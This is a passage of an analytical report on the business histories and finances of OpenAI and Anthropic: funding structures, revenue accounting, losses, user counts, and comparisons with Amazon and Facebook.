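The nonprofit's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, are consistent with that account. They show $130.5 million in donations from 2016 to 2019, about 13% of the announced figure, and no income from selling services. The table splits the first three years' spending into pay and everything else, in rounded millions of dollars.

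| Year | Donations | Spending | Pay | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 38.4 |

Researchers were expensive from the beginning. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million in 2016, a sixth of its spending that year. But pay levelled off after 2017, and other costs roughly tripled each year. The summary doesn't itemise those costs, but compute was very likely the main reason they grew.

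Donations were also unreliable. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a note attached to its 2018 filing, records that a $20 million pledge from 2017 did not arrive until 2018. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld money in late 2017 during an argument over who would control a proposed for-profit company, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, paid salaries in the meantime. Musk left the board in February 2018.

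### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff of about 100 into it. OpenAI (2019) said it did this because it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. The nonprofit's own spending dropped to $3.3 million in 2019, and its tax filings since then cover only a small part of OpenAI.

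OpenAI called the new form "capped-profit". Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own anything above it. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor signed an agreement that the company's mission came before their returns.

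OpenAI had investors but no product. It said it was working "exclusively" on new technology and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, more than seven times what donors had given in the previous four years. Microsoft (2019) described an exclusive computing partnership to build a platform on Azure, its cloud service, where OpenAI would develop its models. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's purpose when it was founded less than four years earlier, which was to resist giant corporations' control of the technology.

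OpenAI still hoped to avoid running a product business. When it announced the Microsoft deal, it acknowledged that a product was the most obvious way to cover costs, but "that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it.

That plan lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI released what Fortune (2020) called its first commercial product, a paid interface that let programmers send text to its language model and get text back. OpenAI said that commercial products were "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed", and that seeing the system in real use would help make later ones safer. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the interface, and had also licensed the model behind it, GPT-3, to Microsoft for its own products (OpenAI (2020)).

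OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. It has not published accounts for those years, but outside customers very probably first brought in substantial money in 2023, more than seven years after the company was founded.

### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI dropped the cap on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at that point. The Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. (The nonprofit's tax filing for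 2024 had listed total assets of $14.7 million.)

Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose that the company pays out a total of *V* over its life, and that the caps of all its investors and employees add up to *C*. In simplified form, the nonprofit would have received

- *V* − *C* under the old rules, or nothing if *V* is below *C*;
- 0.26*V* under the new ones, if its stake stays at 26%.

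The nonprofit receives the same amount under the old and new rules when *V* = *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35*C*. If the caps came to $100 billion, the new rules would be better for the nonprofit up to total payouts of $135 billion, and the old rules would be better beyond that. The nonprofit therefore gained a share of the payouts from moderate success but lost most of its claim on those from enormous success, which the cap was meant to cover. The Foundation regained some of that claim through a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

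### Anthropic's shareholders and its trust

OpenAI's 2018 tax filing lists Dario Amodei as a research director earning $384,167. In 2021 he and six others founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation rather than a nonprofit, so it could sell shares from the beginning.

Anthropic spent about two years on research before releasing its first product, Claude, in March 2023. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's revenue reached $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. Substantial outside sales therefore began by 2025 at the latest, and most likely in 2024.

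Anthropic argued that its legal form only permits directors to weigh the public's interests and doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. It therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Anthropic S-1 sets out how the trust, the founders and the shareholders divide the votes.

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
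| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Class A shareholders split the other 49.9% of the vote, so an investor with a tenth of the class has about 5%. Outside investors cannot outvote the founders as long as the founders' company casts its votes together.

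On paper, the trust has more power than the founders, because a majority of the board can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders will largely run Anthropic through Class F and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On this reading, the trust would take over only after enough founders had left. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger position, at least formally, because it appoints the whole board and owns about a quarter of the company, while Anthropic's trust has no claim on the profits.

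### Did costs force the change?

OpenAI says its research became too expensive for donors to fund. In an account published in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit over its change of course, it said the founders had concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. OpenAI had reason to choose its evidence carefully, but older evidence supports this account. Its tax filings show non-pay costs tripling, and Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019) compared this with the charity United Way, which raised $4.6 billion a year. Musk himself had agreed about the cost, telling the founders in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

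Even the full $1 billion pledge would not have lasted a year at that rate. OpenAI could presumably have continued on grants, at the scale of the Allen Institute for AI, but only if it gave up competing with Google to build the most capable systems. High costs explain why OpenAI needed investors, but they don't explain as well why it needed customers, since it still hoped to leave the selling to Microsoft when it took Microsoft's money in 2019.

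OpenAI's early record is evidence against the rival explanation that the founders always meant to sell products. OpenAI disclaimed commercial products in 2016, and its nonprofit never reported any sales income. The disclaimer carries somewhat less weight because OpenAI made it in an application for charitable status, and the same application reserved OpenAI's ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

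OpenAI's founders were interested in forming a company well before its first product. In notes that OpenAI published of a September 2017 call, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation and "not lose moral high ground". He registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose that same month, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute. So the plan to take investors' money is almost as old as OpenAI, but the evidence for a plan to sell products starts in 2019.

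Neither explanation fits DeepMind well. It never depended on donors, and venture capitalists funded it years before it had anything to sell. After Google bought it, DeepMind did not need to find customers, and for about a decade Google paid for research that mostly did not become products.

The second explanation fits Anthropic best. Its founders chose a corporate form that let them sell shares to investors, who would hope for a return, so the founders must have expected to sell something eventually. Several of them had also worked at OpenAI while it was running short of donations.

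## Revenue and losses

Anthropic recognised $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI told its investors it took in about $10 billion. Adjusted for inflation, either sum would have funded Bell Labs at its 1975 size for more than two years. Part of Sawyer's first test is earning billions of dollars in revenue from selling software, and both companies met that requirement in a single quarter.

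Annual revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to state because neither has sold at its current level for a full year. In autumn 2026, annual figures range from $40 billion to $70 billion for OpenAI and from $35 billion to $81 billion for Anthropic. Almost all of the spread comes from arithmetic and accounting choices, and there is no serious dispute about how much customers paid.

### Turning a quarter into a year

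The table shows how fast Anthropic's recognised revenue has grown. The figures for 2026 come from Sacra, an investment research site that draws on the company's filing. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from Fortune (2026), and the figure for the third comes from Rijo. The figures for the other two quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ millions | Growth on the previous quarter |
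| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 376 | |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but only to the pace of late 2025. Part of the slowdown came from contractual discounts and price cuts on new models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. With that amount added back, growth would have been about 52%.

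Four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion. Anthropic's own run-rate figure, for 31 October, is about $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, sets out how the company calculates it:

run-rate revenue = 13 × *U* + 12 × *S*

where *U* is the usage fees from the last 28 days and *S* is one month's subscription fees. (Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days.) An extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run-rate. Ehsan calculates that it stood at about $71 billion a month earlier, so October alone added $10 billion.

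The $68 billion figure is based on an average day between July and September, and the $81 billion figure is based on October. Recognised revenue for the twelve months to September was lower, at $35.3 billion.

Anthropic warns that its run-rate isn't a forecast, that no outsider has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The company also expects its growth to slow, possibly sharply. The run-rate can include revenue from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage rules. Anthropic estimates that these customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue this year, according to Nolan. That would be roughly $2 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months.

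Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four in the same way gives $40 billion, against an annualised figure of about $50 billion for the end of September. This gap is stranger than Anthropic's. If the $50 billion is September's revenue times twelve, OpenAI earned about $4.2 billion in September and only about $2.9 billion in each of July and August. Such a jump is possible, since demand for OpenAI's newer models was growing quickly. The company may also have annualised a shorter period at the end of the month, or counted contracts that had just started. No public OpenAI filing sets out the formula, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

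### The cloud provider's share and the October dispute

Both developers sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The provider collects the customer's payment and keeps part of it, so the developer has to decide whether to count the whole payment as revenue or only the part it receives.

Under US accounting rules, how much revenue a developer records from sales through a cloud provider depends on its role. If the developer controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, it is the seller and records the full price. If the cloud provider is the seller, the developer records only its own share. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna on how Anthropic and OpenAI record these sales. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record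 all $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with the rules.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the provider keeps $20 of the $100 and that the developer's other costs are $50.

| | Full price recorded | Own share recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Provider's cut, as an expense | $20 | None |
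| Other costs | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

Recording the full price of a sale makes a company look larger and less profitable per dollar of sales, but doesn't change its profit in dollars.

This difference led to a brief scandal over OpenAI's revenue. In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that the company's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion, based on information it had given investors. On 8 October the Financial Times reported from investor documents that the figure was close to $50 billion, and the $20 billion gap raised doubts about the strength of the whole AI business, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The next day, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* that OpenAI had responded by giving investors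 a target for annualised revenue.

According to Mills, the $70 billion figure came from restating OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, which includes the money that cloud partners keep, so that investors could compare the two companies. The people who told Axios this were unnamed, and the explanation suits OpenAI. It is still credible, because McKenna describes the same difference in method and OpenAI's later results fit the lower number.

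*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed. That reads too much into it, since OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales between September and October. But the complaint has some basis, because a restatement that adds 40% to a company's revenue is useless to anyone who doesn't know the figure was restated.

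The dispute also makes it possible to ask which company is really larger. If the same 40% applies to OpenAI's third quarter, its $10 billion becomes about $14 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. Converting in the other direction requires the portion of Anthropic's sales that goes through cloud partners. It was about 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that works through the notes to Anthropic's accounts. If partners keep a fraction *s* of those sales, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on OpenAI's stricter method is

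$16.96 billion × (1 − 0.48*s*).

If *s* is 20%, that is $15.3 billion. Partners would have to keep about 85% for Anthropic's revenue to fall to OpenAI's level, which is hard to believe. So Anthropic was ahead on either method, by perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion rather than the $7 billion in the published figures.

### Anthropic's first half, line by line

Anthropic's accounts for January to June 2026 include one of the largest half-year net losses of any company, although its business roughly covered its costs. The table goes from revenue to net loss, combining figures from 华尔街见闻 and Rijo with the compute expense in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Two lines are calculated by subtraction.

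| Line | $ millions |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue from usage fees | 13,064 |
| Revenue from subscriptions | 3,222 |
| **Total revenue** | **16,286** |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8,945 |
| All other operating costs (by subtraction) | −8,034 |
| **Operating result** | **−693** |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar contracts | −72,388 |
| Interest, tax and everything else (by subtraction) | −7,667 |
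| **Net result** | **−80,748** |

Compute cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Other operating costs include staff, cloud partners' fees and advertising. Anthropic counts the compute it gives free users as a sales and marketing cost, reasoning that free access attracts paying customers.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, so given its half-year total, it must have lost about $1.67 billion in the first. Its results improved mainly because sales grew much faster than the cost of compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes a ratio that the company calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

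Most of the net loss comes from revaluing convertible notes, which is recorded below the operating line and is unrelated to the sale of AI models. For example, if an investor can exchange a $100 loan for ten shares and the share price rises from $10 to $50, the company records a $400 loss because those shares are now worth $500. Once the investor takes the shares, the company no longer has a debt to revalue.

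Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice, so losses of this kind should mostly end. In November, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on the first day of trading (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which would have caused another enormous loss if the notes had still been outstanding. The revaluation does correspond to a real cost, but existing shareholders bear it rather than the company. They own a smaller part of Anthropic than they would if it had waited and sold fewer shares at the higher price.

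Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the same six months, despite the operating loss. About $2.3 billion of the difference is share-based pay and charitable contributions, which count as costs but use no cash. The remaining $2.3 billion probably comes from interest on the company's large cash balance and from timing, as when customers pay in advance or Anthropic has yet to pay a supplier.

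### Why the third quarter went back into loss

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, turning a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. The company attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

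Anthropic has to forecast demand well in advance because it usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). For the third quarter of 2026, it would have had to book between January and September 2025, when its revenue was still below $1.4 billion a quarter. Demand then exceeded what it had booked, so it had to rent more capacity at short notice and at a higher price.

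The $5.0 billion is the whole cost of that compute, and Anthropic would have had to pay something for it in any case. Only the premium was avoidable. If short-term compute costs a fraction *p* more than the same capacity under a long contract, the premium in billions of dollars is

5.0 − 5.0 / (1 + *p*).

This equals the $567 million operating loss when *p* is about 13%. Anthropic calls the price difference significant, so the premium very likely accounts for the whole loss.

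The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted profit, which excludes the donations and staff pay in shares, was $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue. This profit was slightly larger than in the second quarter, but the margin fell from 19%, and that fall reflects the cost of compute.

As long as Anthropic keeps growing this fast, the premium seems to be an ordinary cost of that growth, because a company that always needs more compute than it planned for will always pay extra. Long contracts reduce the premium, but they commit Anthropic to paying for most of the contracted capacity even if demand falls short.

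### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter to about $10 billion, nearly three times its level a year earlier, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). These figures were leaked, although several outlets obtained the same revenue figure.

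The table compares the two companies' adjusted results. Anthropic's second-quarter profit is calculated from its 19% margin, and each company's costs are calculated from its revenue and its profit or loss.

| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, $ billions | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted costs, $ billions | 16.8 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
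| Adjusted operating result, $ billions | −10.1 | −10.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Result as a share of revenue | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent 85 cents. OpenAI's loss shrank relative to its revenue but grew in dollars, because each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of additional cost, compared with about 95 cents at Anthropic. OpenAI can't become profitable through growth until its additional cost per extra dollar of revenue falls below a dollar.

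The difference in how the companies record partner sales doesn't explain any of this. Recording the full price of those sales would add the same amount to OpenAI's revenue and costs, so the loss would still be $10.9 billion, though it would be a smaller percentage of revenue, at roughly 78%.

OpenAI's true loss is probably larger than $10.9 billion. If that figure leaves out staff pay in shares, as is usual, the operating loss under standard accounting rules is higher by the value of those shares, which could be large because AI researchers are highly paid. The net loss would also include interest, tax and any revaluation of financial contracts. Such exclusions can matter a great deal. In the third quarter, Anthropic had both an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Comparing OpenAI's $10.9 billion with Anthropic's $23.3 billion therefore doesn't show that Anthropic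 did worse, because the two figures measure different things.

A loss on this scale isn't unusual for a laboratory. DeepMind's losses were larger relative to its revenue until 2019, but Google covered them. OpenAI has no parent company, so investors have to cover its losses, and they expect to get their money back from future customers.

### Businesses and consumers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. In the first half of 2026, usage fees, mostly from companies, made up 80% of revenue. Subscriptions made up the other 20%, which includes plans for individuals, teams and large companies. Anthropic does not publish the split between these plans, but personal subscribers must supply less than a fifth of its revenue. 华尔街见闻 suspects that their share is much lower.

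A fairly small number of customers account for much of the rest. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each, according to Rijo. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none alone reached 10%.

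Existing customers have also increased their spending. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then. (Anthropic excludes individual subscribers from the calculation because they pay a fixed price.) Software companies are usually pleased with 120%. Spending can also fall quickly, since a customer who pays by usage can cut its bill in a week without cancelling anything.

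OpenAI started with consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November 2026 that businesses now provide most of its revenue, according to Landymore. The company's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion. Advertising in ChatGPT is still a small source of revenue, at an annualised $1 billion in August.

Anthropic is plainly a large commercial software seller, but not the kind sawyer's test describes, which sells directly to hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic takes most of its money from organisations, and nearly half of its money arrives through another company's cloud. OpenAI comes closer to the description, but it too is moving towards business customers.

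### Facebook and Amazon at the same age

The table matches the companies by age to test sawyer's comparison with Facebook and Amazon. The Facebook and Amazon figures come from their annual reports and Facebook's 2012 prospectus. OpenAI's nine-month revenue is an estimate based on its reported growth.

| Company and period | Age in years | Revenue | In 2026 dollars | Growth on a year earlier | Operating result |
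| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 5 | $33.2 billion | $33.2 billion | 1,206% | Loss of $1.3 billion |
| Amazon, 1999 | 5 | $1.64 billion | $3.3 billion | 169% | Loss of $606 million |
| Facebook, 2009 | 5 | $777 million | $1.2 billion | 186% | Profit of $262 million |
| OpenAI, first nine months of 2026 | Nearly 11 | About $22 billion | About $22 billion | Almost 200% in Q3 | Adjusted loss of $21 billion in Q2 and Q3 alone |
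| Amazon, 2005 | 11 | $8.5 billion | $14.5 billion | 23% | Profit of $432 million |
| Facebook, 2015 | 11 | $17.9 billion | $25 billion | 44% | Profit of $6.2 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | 31 | $717 billion | $740 billion | 12% | Profit of $80 billion |
| Meta (formerly Facebook), 2025 | 21 | $201 billion | $208 billion | 22% | Profit of $83 billion |

Frontier AI developers now take in much more revenue than Amazon and Facebook did in their early years. Anthropic's revenue over nine months was about ten times Amazon's for all of 1999, adjusted for inflation. Amazon first reached $33 billion in annual revenue in 2010, and Facebook did so in 2017. Both companies are still far larger than Anthropic. Even at its October pace, Anthropic would need about two and a half years to match Meta's 2025 revenue.

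People often defend AI companies' losses by pointing to Amazon, which lost money for years before becoming one of the most profitable companies in the world. Amazon made a net loss every year until 2003. Its losses totaled $3.0 billion by the end of 2002, or between $5 billion and $6 billion in 2026 dollars, and its later profits did not cover them until 2009. Facebook lost $194 million over 2007 and 2008 combined, and its net profit of $229 million in 2009 more than covered that loss.

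Amazon's early losses are a poor precedent for OpenAI's. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses as much in about seven weeks as Amazon lost in its first eight years, even though the OpenAI figure is adjusted in ways that make the loss look smaller and the Amazon figure is its full net loss. Both older companies were also profitable by the age of eleven. OpenAI compares better when the years are counted from each company's first product, because Amazon was still losing heavily in 1999 and 2000, four or five years after it opened its shop. But Amazon's operating loss in those years was between 30% and 40% of its revenue, while OpenAI's was 109%. Like the young Amazon, OpenAI has chosen to spend ahead of its sales, but Amazon's success is weak evidence that this will pay off at many times the cost.

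Anthropic fits the comparison better. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about 4% of revenue, between Amazon's 37% loss and Facebook's 34% profit at the same age. Its lifetime losses are also modest, excluding the revalued notes. Mowshowitz notes that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion beyond what customers paid. That is more than Amazon ever lost, even adjusted for inflation, but Anthropic has far more revenue than Amazon did when it was losing money.

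Anthropic's costs do not resemble Facebook's. Its compute bill is 55 cents per dollar of revenue, about midway between Facebook's direct costs of 29 cents in 2009 and Amazon's of 82 cents in 1999. Facebook could serve another user at very little cost once it had written its software, while Amazon had to buy and post every book. The measures don't match exactly, since the compute bill appears to include training new models as well as serving customers, but an AI model clearly costs more to run for each customer than a social network does.

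A closer comparison is Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that Amazon started in 2006. It also charges mostly businesses, and mostly by usage, for work done on expensive computers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46 billion, according to Ehsan, nearly three times Anthropic's. Anthropic reached $17 billion in quarterly revenue about three and a half years after it released Claude, while Amazon Web Services took about fifteen years to reach that level.

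## Users and products

In early December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 100 million of them paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg. Sawyer's first test is whether a company sells software directly to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI passes if free users count, but about 92% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and the paying users alone do not yet number in the hundreds of millions.

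### What counts as a user

Weekly active users are the people or accounts that used a product at least once in seven days. Monthly active users are measured the same way over about thirty days, so the monthly number is always at least as large. Registered users are everyone who ever opened an account, even if they used the product only once. None of these is an exact count of people, since someone with separate accounts for home and work can be counted twice.

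A new product's user count can depend heavily on how "user" is defined. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, in August 2026. On 21 October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, showed more than 4 million people using Muse in some way each week, but only a little over 3 million giving it an instruction. Any of these figures could be reported as Muse's number of users, but because their dates differ, they don't show how many people stopped using it.

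A chatbot's users are even harder to count when it is built into another product. People have to choose to open ChatGPT, but they may tap on Meta AI, Meta's older assistant, while doing something else in WhatsApp or Instagram. Google puts AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, so a person looking up a train time may read one without having asked for it. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes Google's AI answers and its traditional search merging into one product. Once that happens, the number of people who use Google's AI will be close to the number who use Google.

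### The latest counts

| Product | Latest company figure | Date | What the company counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million pay | December 2026 | Weekly users |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | October 2026 | Monthly users |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion | October 2025 | Monthly users, across Meta's apps |
| Muse | Over 10 million | October 2026 | Accounts in the US and Canada |
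| Grok | 117 million | March 2026 | Monthly users |
| Claude | None | | |

The Gemini figure rose by 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The Meta AI figure is more than a year old and comes from a summary of an earnings call, BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The Grok figure is from SpaceX's S-1, which doesn't explain how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X.

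Gemini's one billion users are counted monthly and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly, so the gap between them is larger than it looks. Forecasts from the market research firm Emarketer allow a rough conversion. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 30% of American internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, and 21.8% Gemini. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives Emarketer's forecasts as 36.6% and 27.4%. It doesn't call these figures weekly, and they are most likely monthly. If so, both products have about four-fifths as many weekly users as monthly ones, which would give Gemini around 800 million weekly users and ChatGPT nearly 1.5 billion monthly users. These estimates are rough because they assume the same ratio holds outside the United States.

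The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimates that Gemini has fewer users than Google reports. Using the same method for every product, it estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 and Gemini had 662 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's own figure for Gemini at the time was 900 million. Some of the difference may come from people who reach Gemini through Android phones rather than by opening the app.

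Anthropic doesn't publish a user count for Claude, so only estimates are available. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had about 245 million monthly users in May. Another tracking firm, Similarweb, counted only mobile apps and estimated 157 million in August, up from 9 million a year before. Emarketer was much more pessimistic, forecasting that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026. That figure appears both with and without "weekly", so at least one version is probably mislabelled. An Emarketer analyst told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Claude's growth since then makes this look somewhat harsh, but Claude is still well behind ChatGPT on every estimate.

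### ChatGPT and Facebook, counted from launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Facebook opened on 4 February 2004. The table compares the two by time since launch. The ChatGPT milestones come from The News in Data and a Korean news report, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). The Facebook figures come from the company's announcements and are rounded.

| Months since launch | ChatGPT, weekly users | Facebook, active users |
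| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–12 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 21–23 | 200 million | 6 million |
| 34–35 | 800 million | 12 million |
| 44 | 1 billion | 50 million |
| 46–47 | 1.2 billion | 58 million |
| 103 | | 1 billion |

Measured from launch, ChatGPT reached a billion users in well under half the time Facebook took. ChatGPT's count was also stricter, since Facebook's figures were monthly or looser. But Facebook was open only to Harvard students at first and didn't admit the general public until September 2006. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook's time to a billion as six years, which is right only if counted from that public opening.

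The internet was also much smaller when Facebook was growing. About 1.4 billion people were online in late 2007, when Facebook was 44 months old, so a billion users would have been nearly three-quarters of them. Roughly 6 billion people are online now, and ChatGPT's first billion users, reached in 44 months, were about 17% of them. Facebook reached 17% of the people then online in about September 2009, 67 months after its launch, with 300 million users. ChatGPT was still faster by this measure, but the gap is smaller than in the time each took to reach a billion users.

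ChatGPT has grown unevenly. Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It announced 900 million in February 2026 and then needed about five more months for the next 100 million, a slowdown that 문 attributes to competition from Google and Anthropic. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that on 2 November the head of OpenAI's consumer products said ChatGPT had gained the following 200 million in two months. But OpenAI was already citing 1.2 billion in late September and was still saying "over 1.2 billion" in December, so either growth has slowed again or the company is waiting to announce a rounder number.

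### Four ways to charge

Subscribers pay the same amount each month however much they use the product, within limits the developer sets. The standard ChatGPT and Claude plans each cost $20 a month, and both companies sell more expensive plans to heavy users. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If the December figure of 100 million covers both groups, the number of people paying rose by about 70% in ten months, while weekly users rose by a third.

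Software builders, who connect their own programs to the developer's models, pay by the token instead. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of one of Anthropic's top models, Claude Fable 5.1, as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. Suppose a programmer's agent reads 5 million tokens of code in a working day and writes 200,000. Before any discounts, the day costs

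5 × $10 + 0.2 × $50 = $60,

or $1,200 over twenty working days. That one programmer brings in as much as sixty people on the $20 plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the biggest driver of the company's growth according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Office workers who don't write code are worth far less. Those on Claude's plan for large companies average under $75 a month, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

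Customers who pay by the token, unlike subscribers, can also run up enormous bills by accident. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports a consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The account is second-hand, and the client is unnamed.

User counts leave out most of the people a frontier AI developer reaches, because they use its models through other companies' products. Someone who asks a shop's customer service bot about a refund may be talking to Claude without knowing it, and is not counted as a Claude user. Telephone subscribers used Bell Labs' switches in much the same way.

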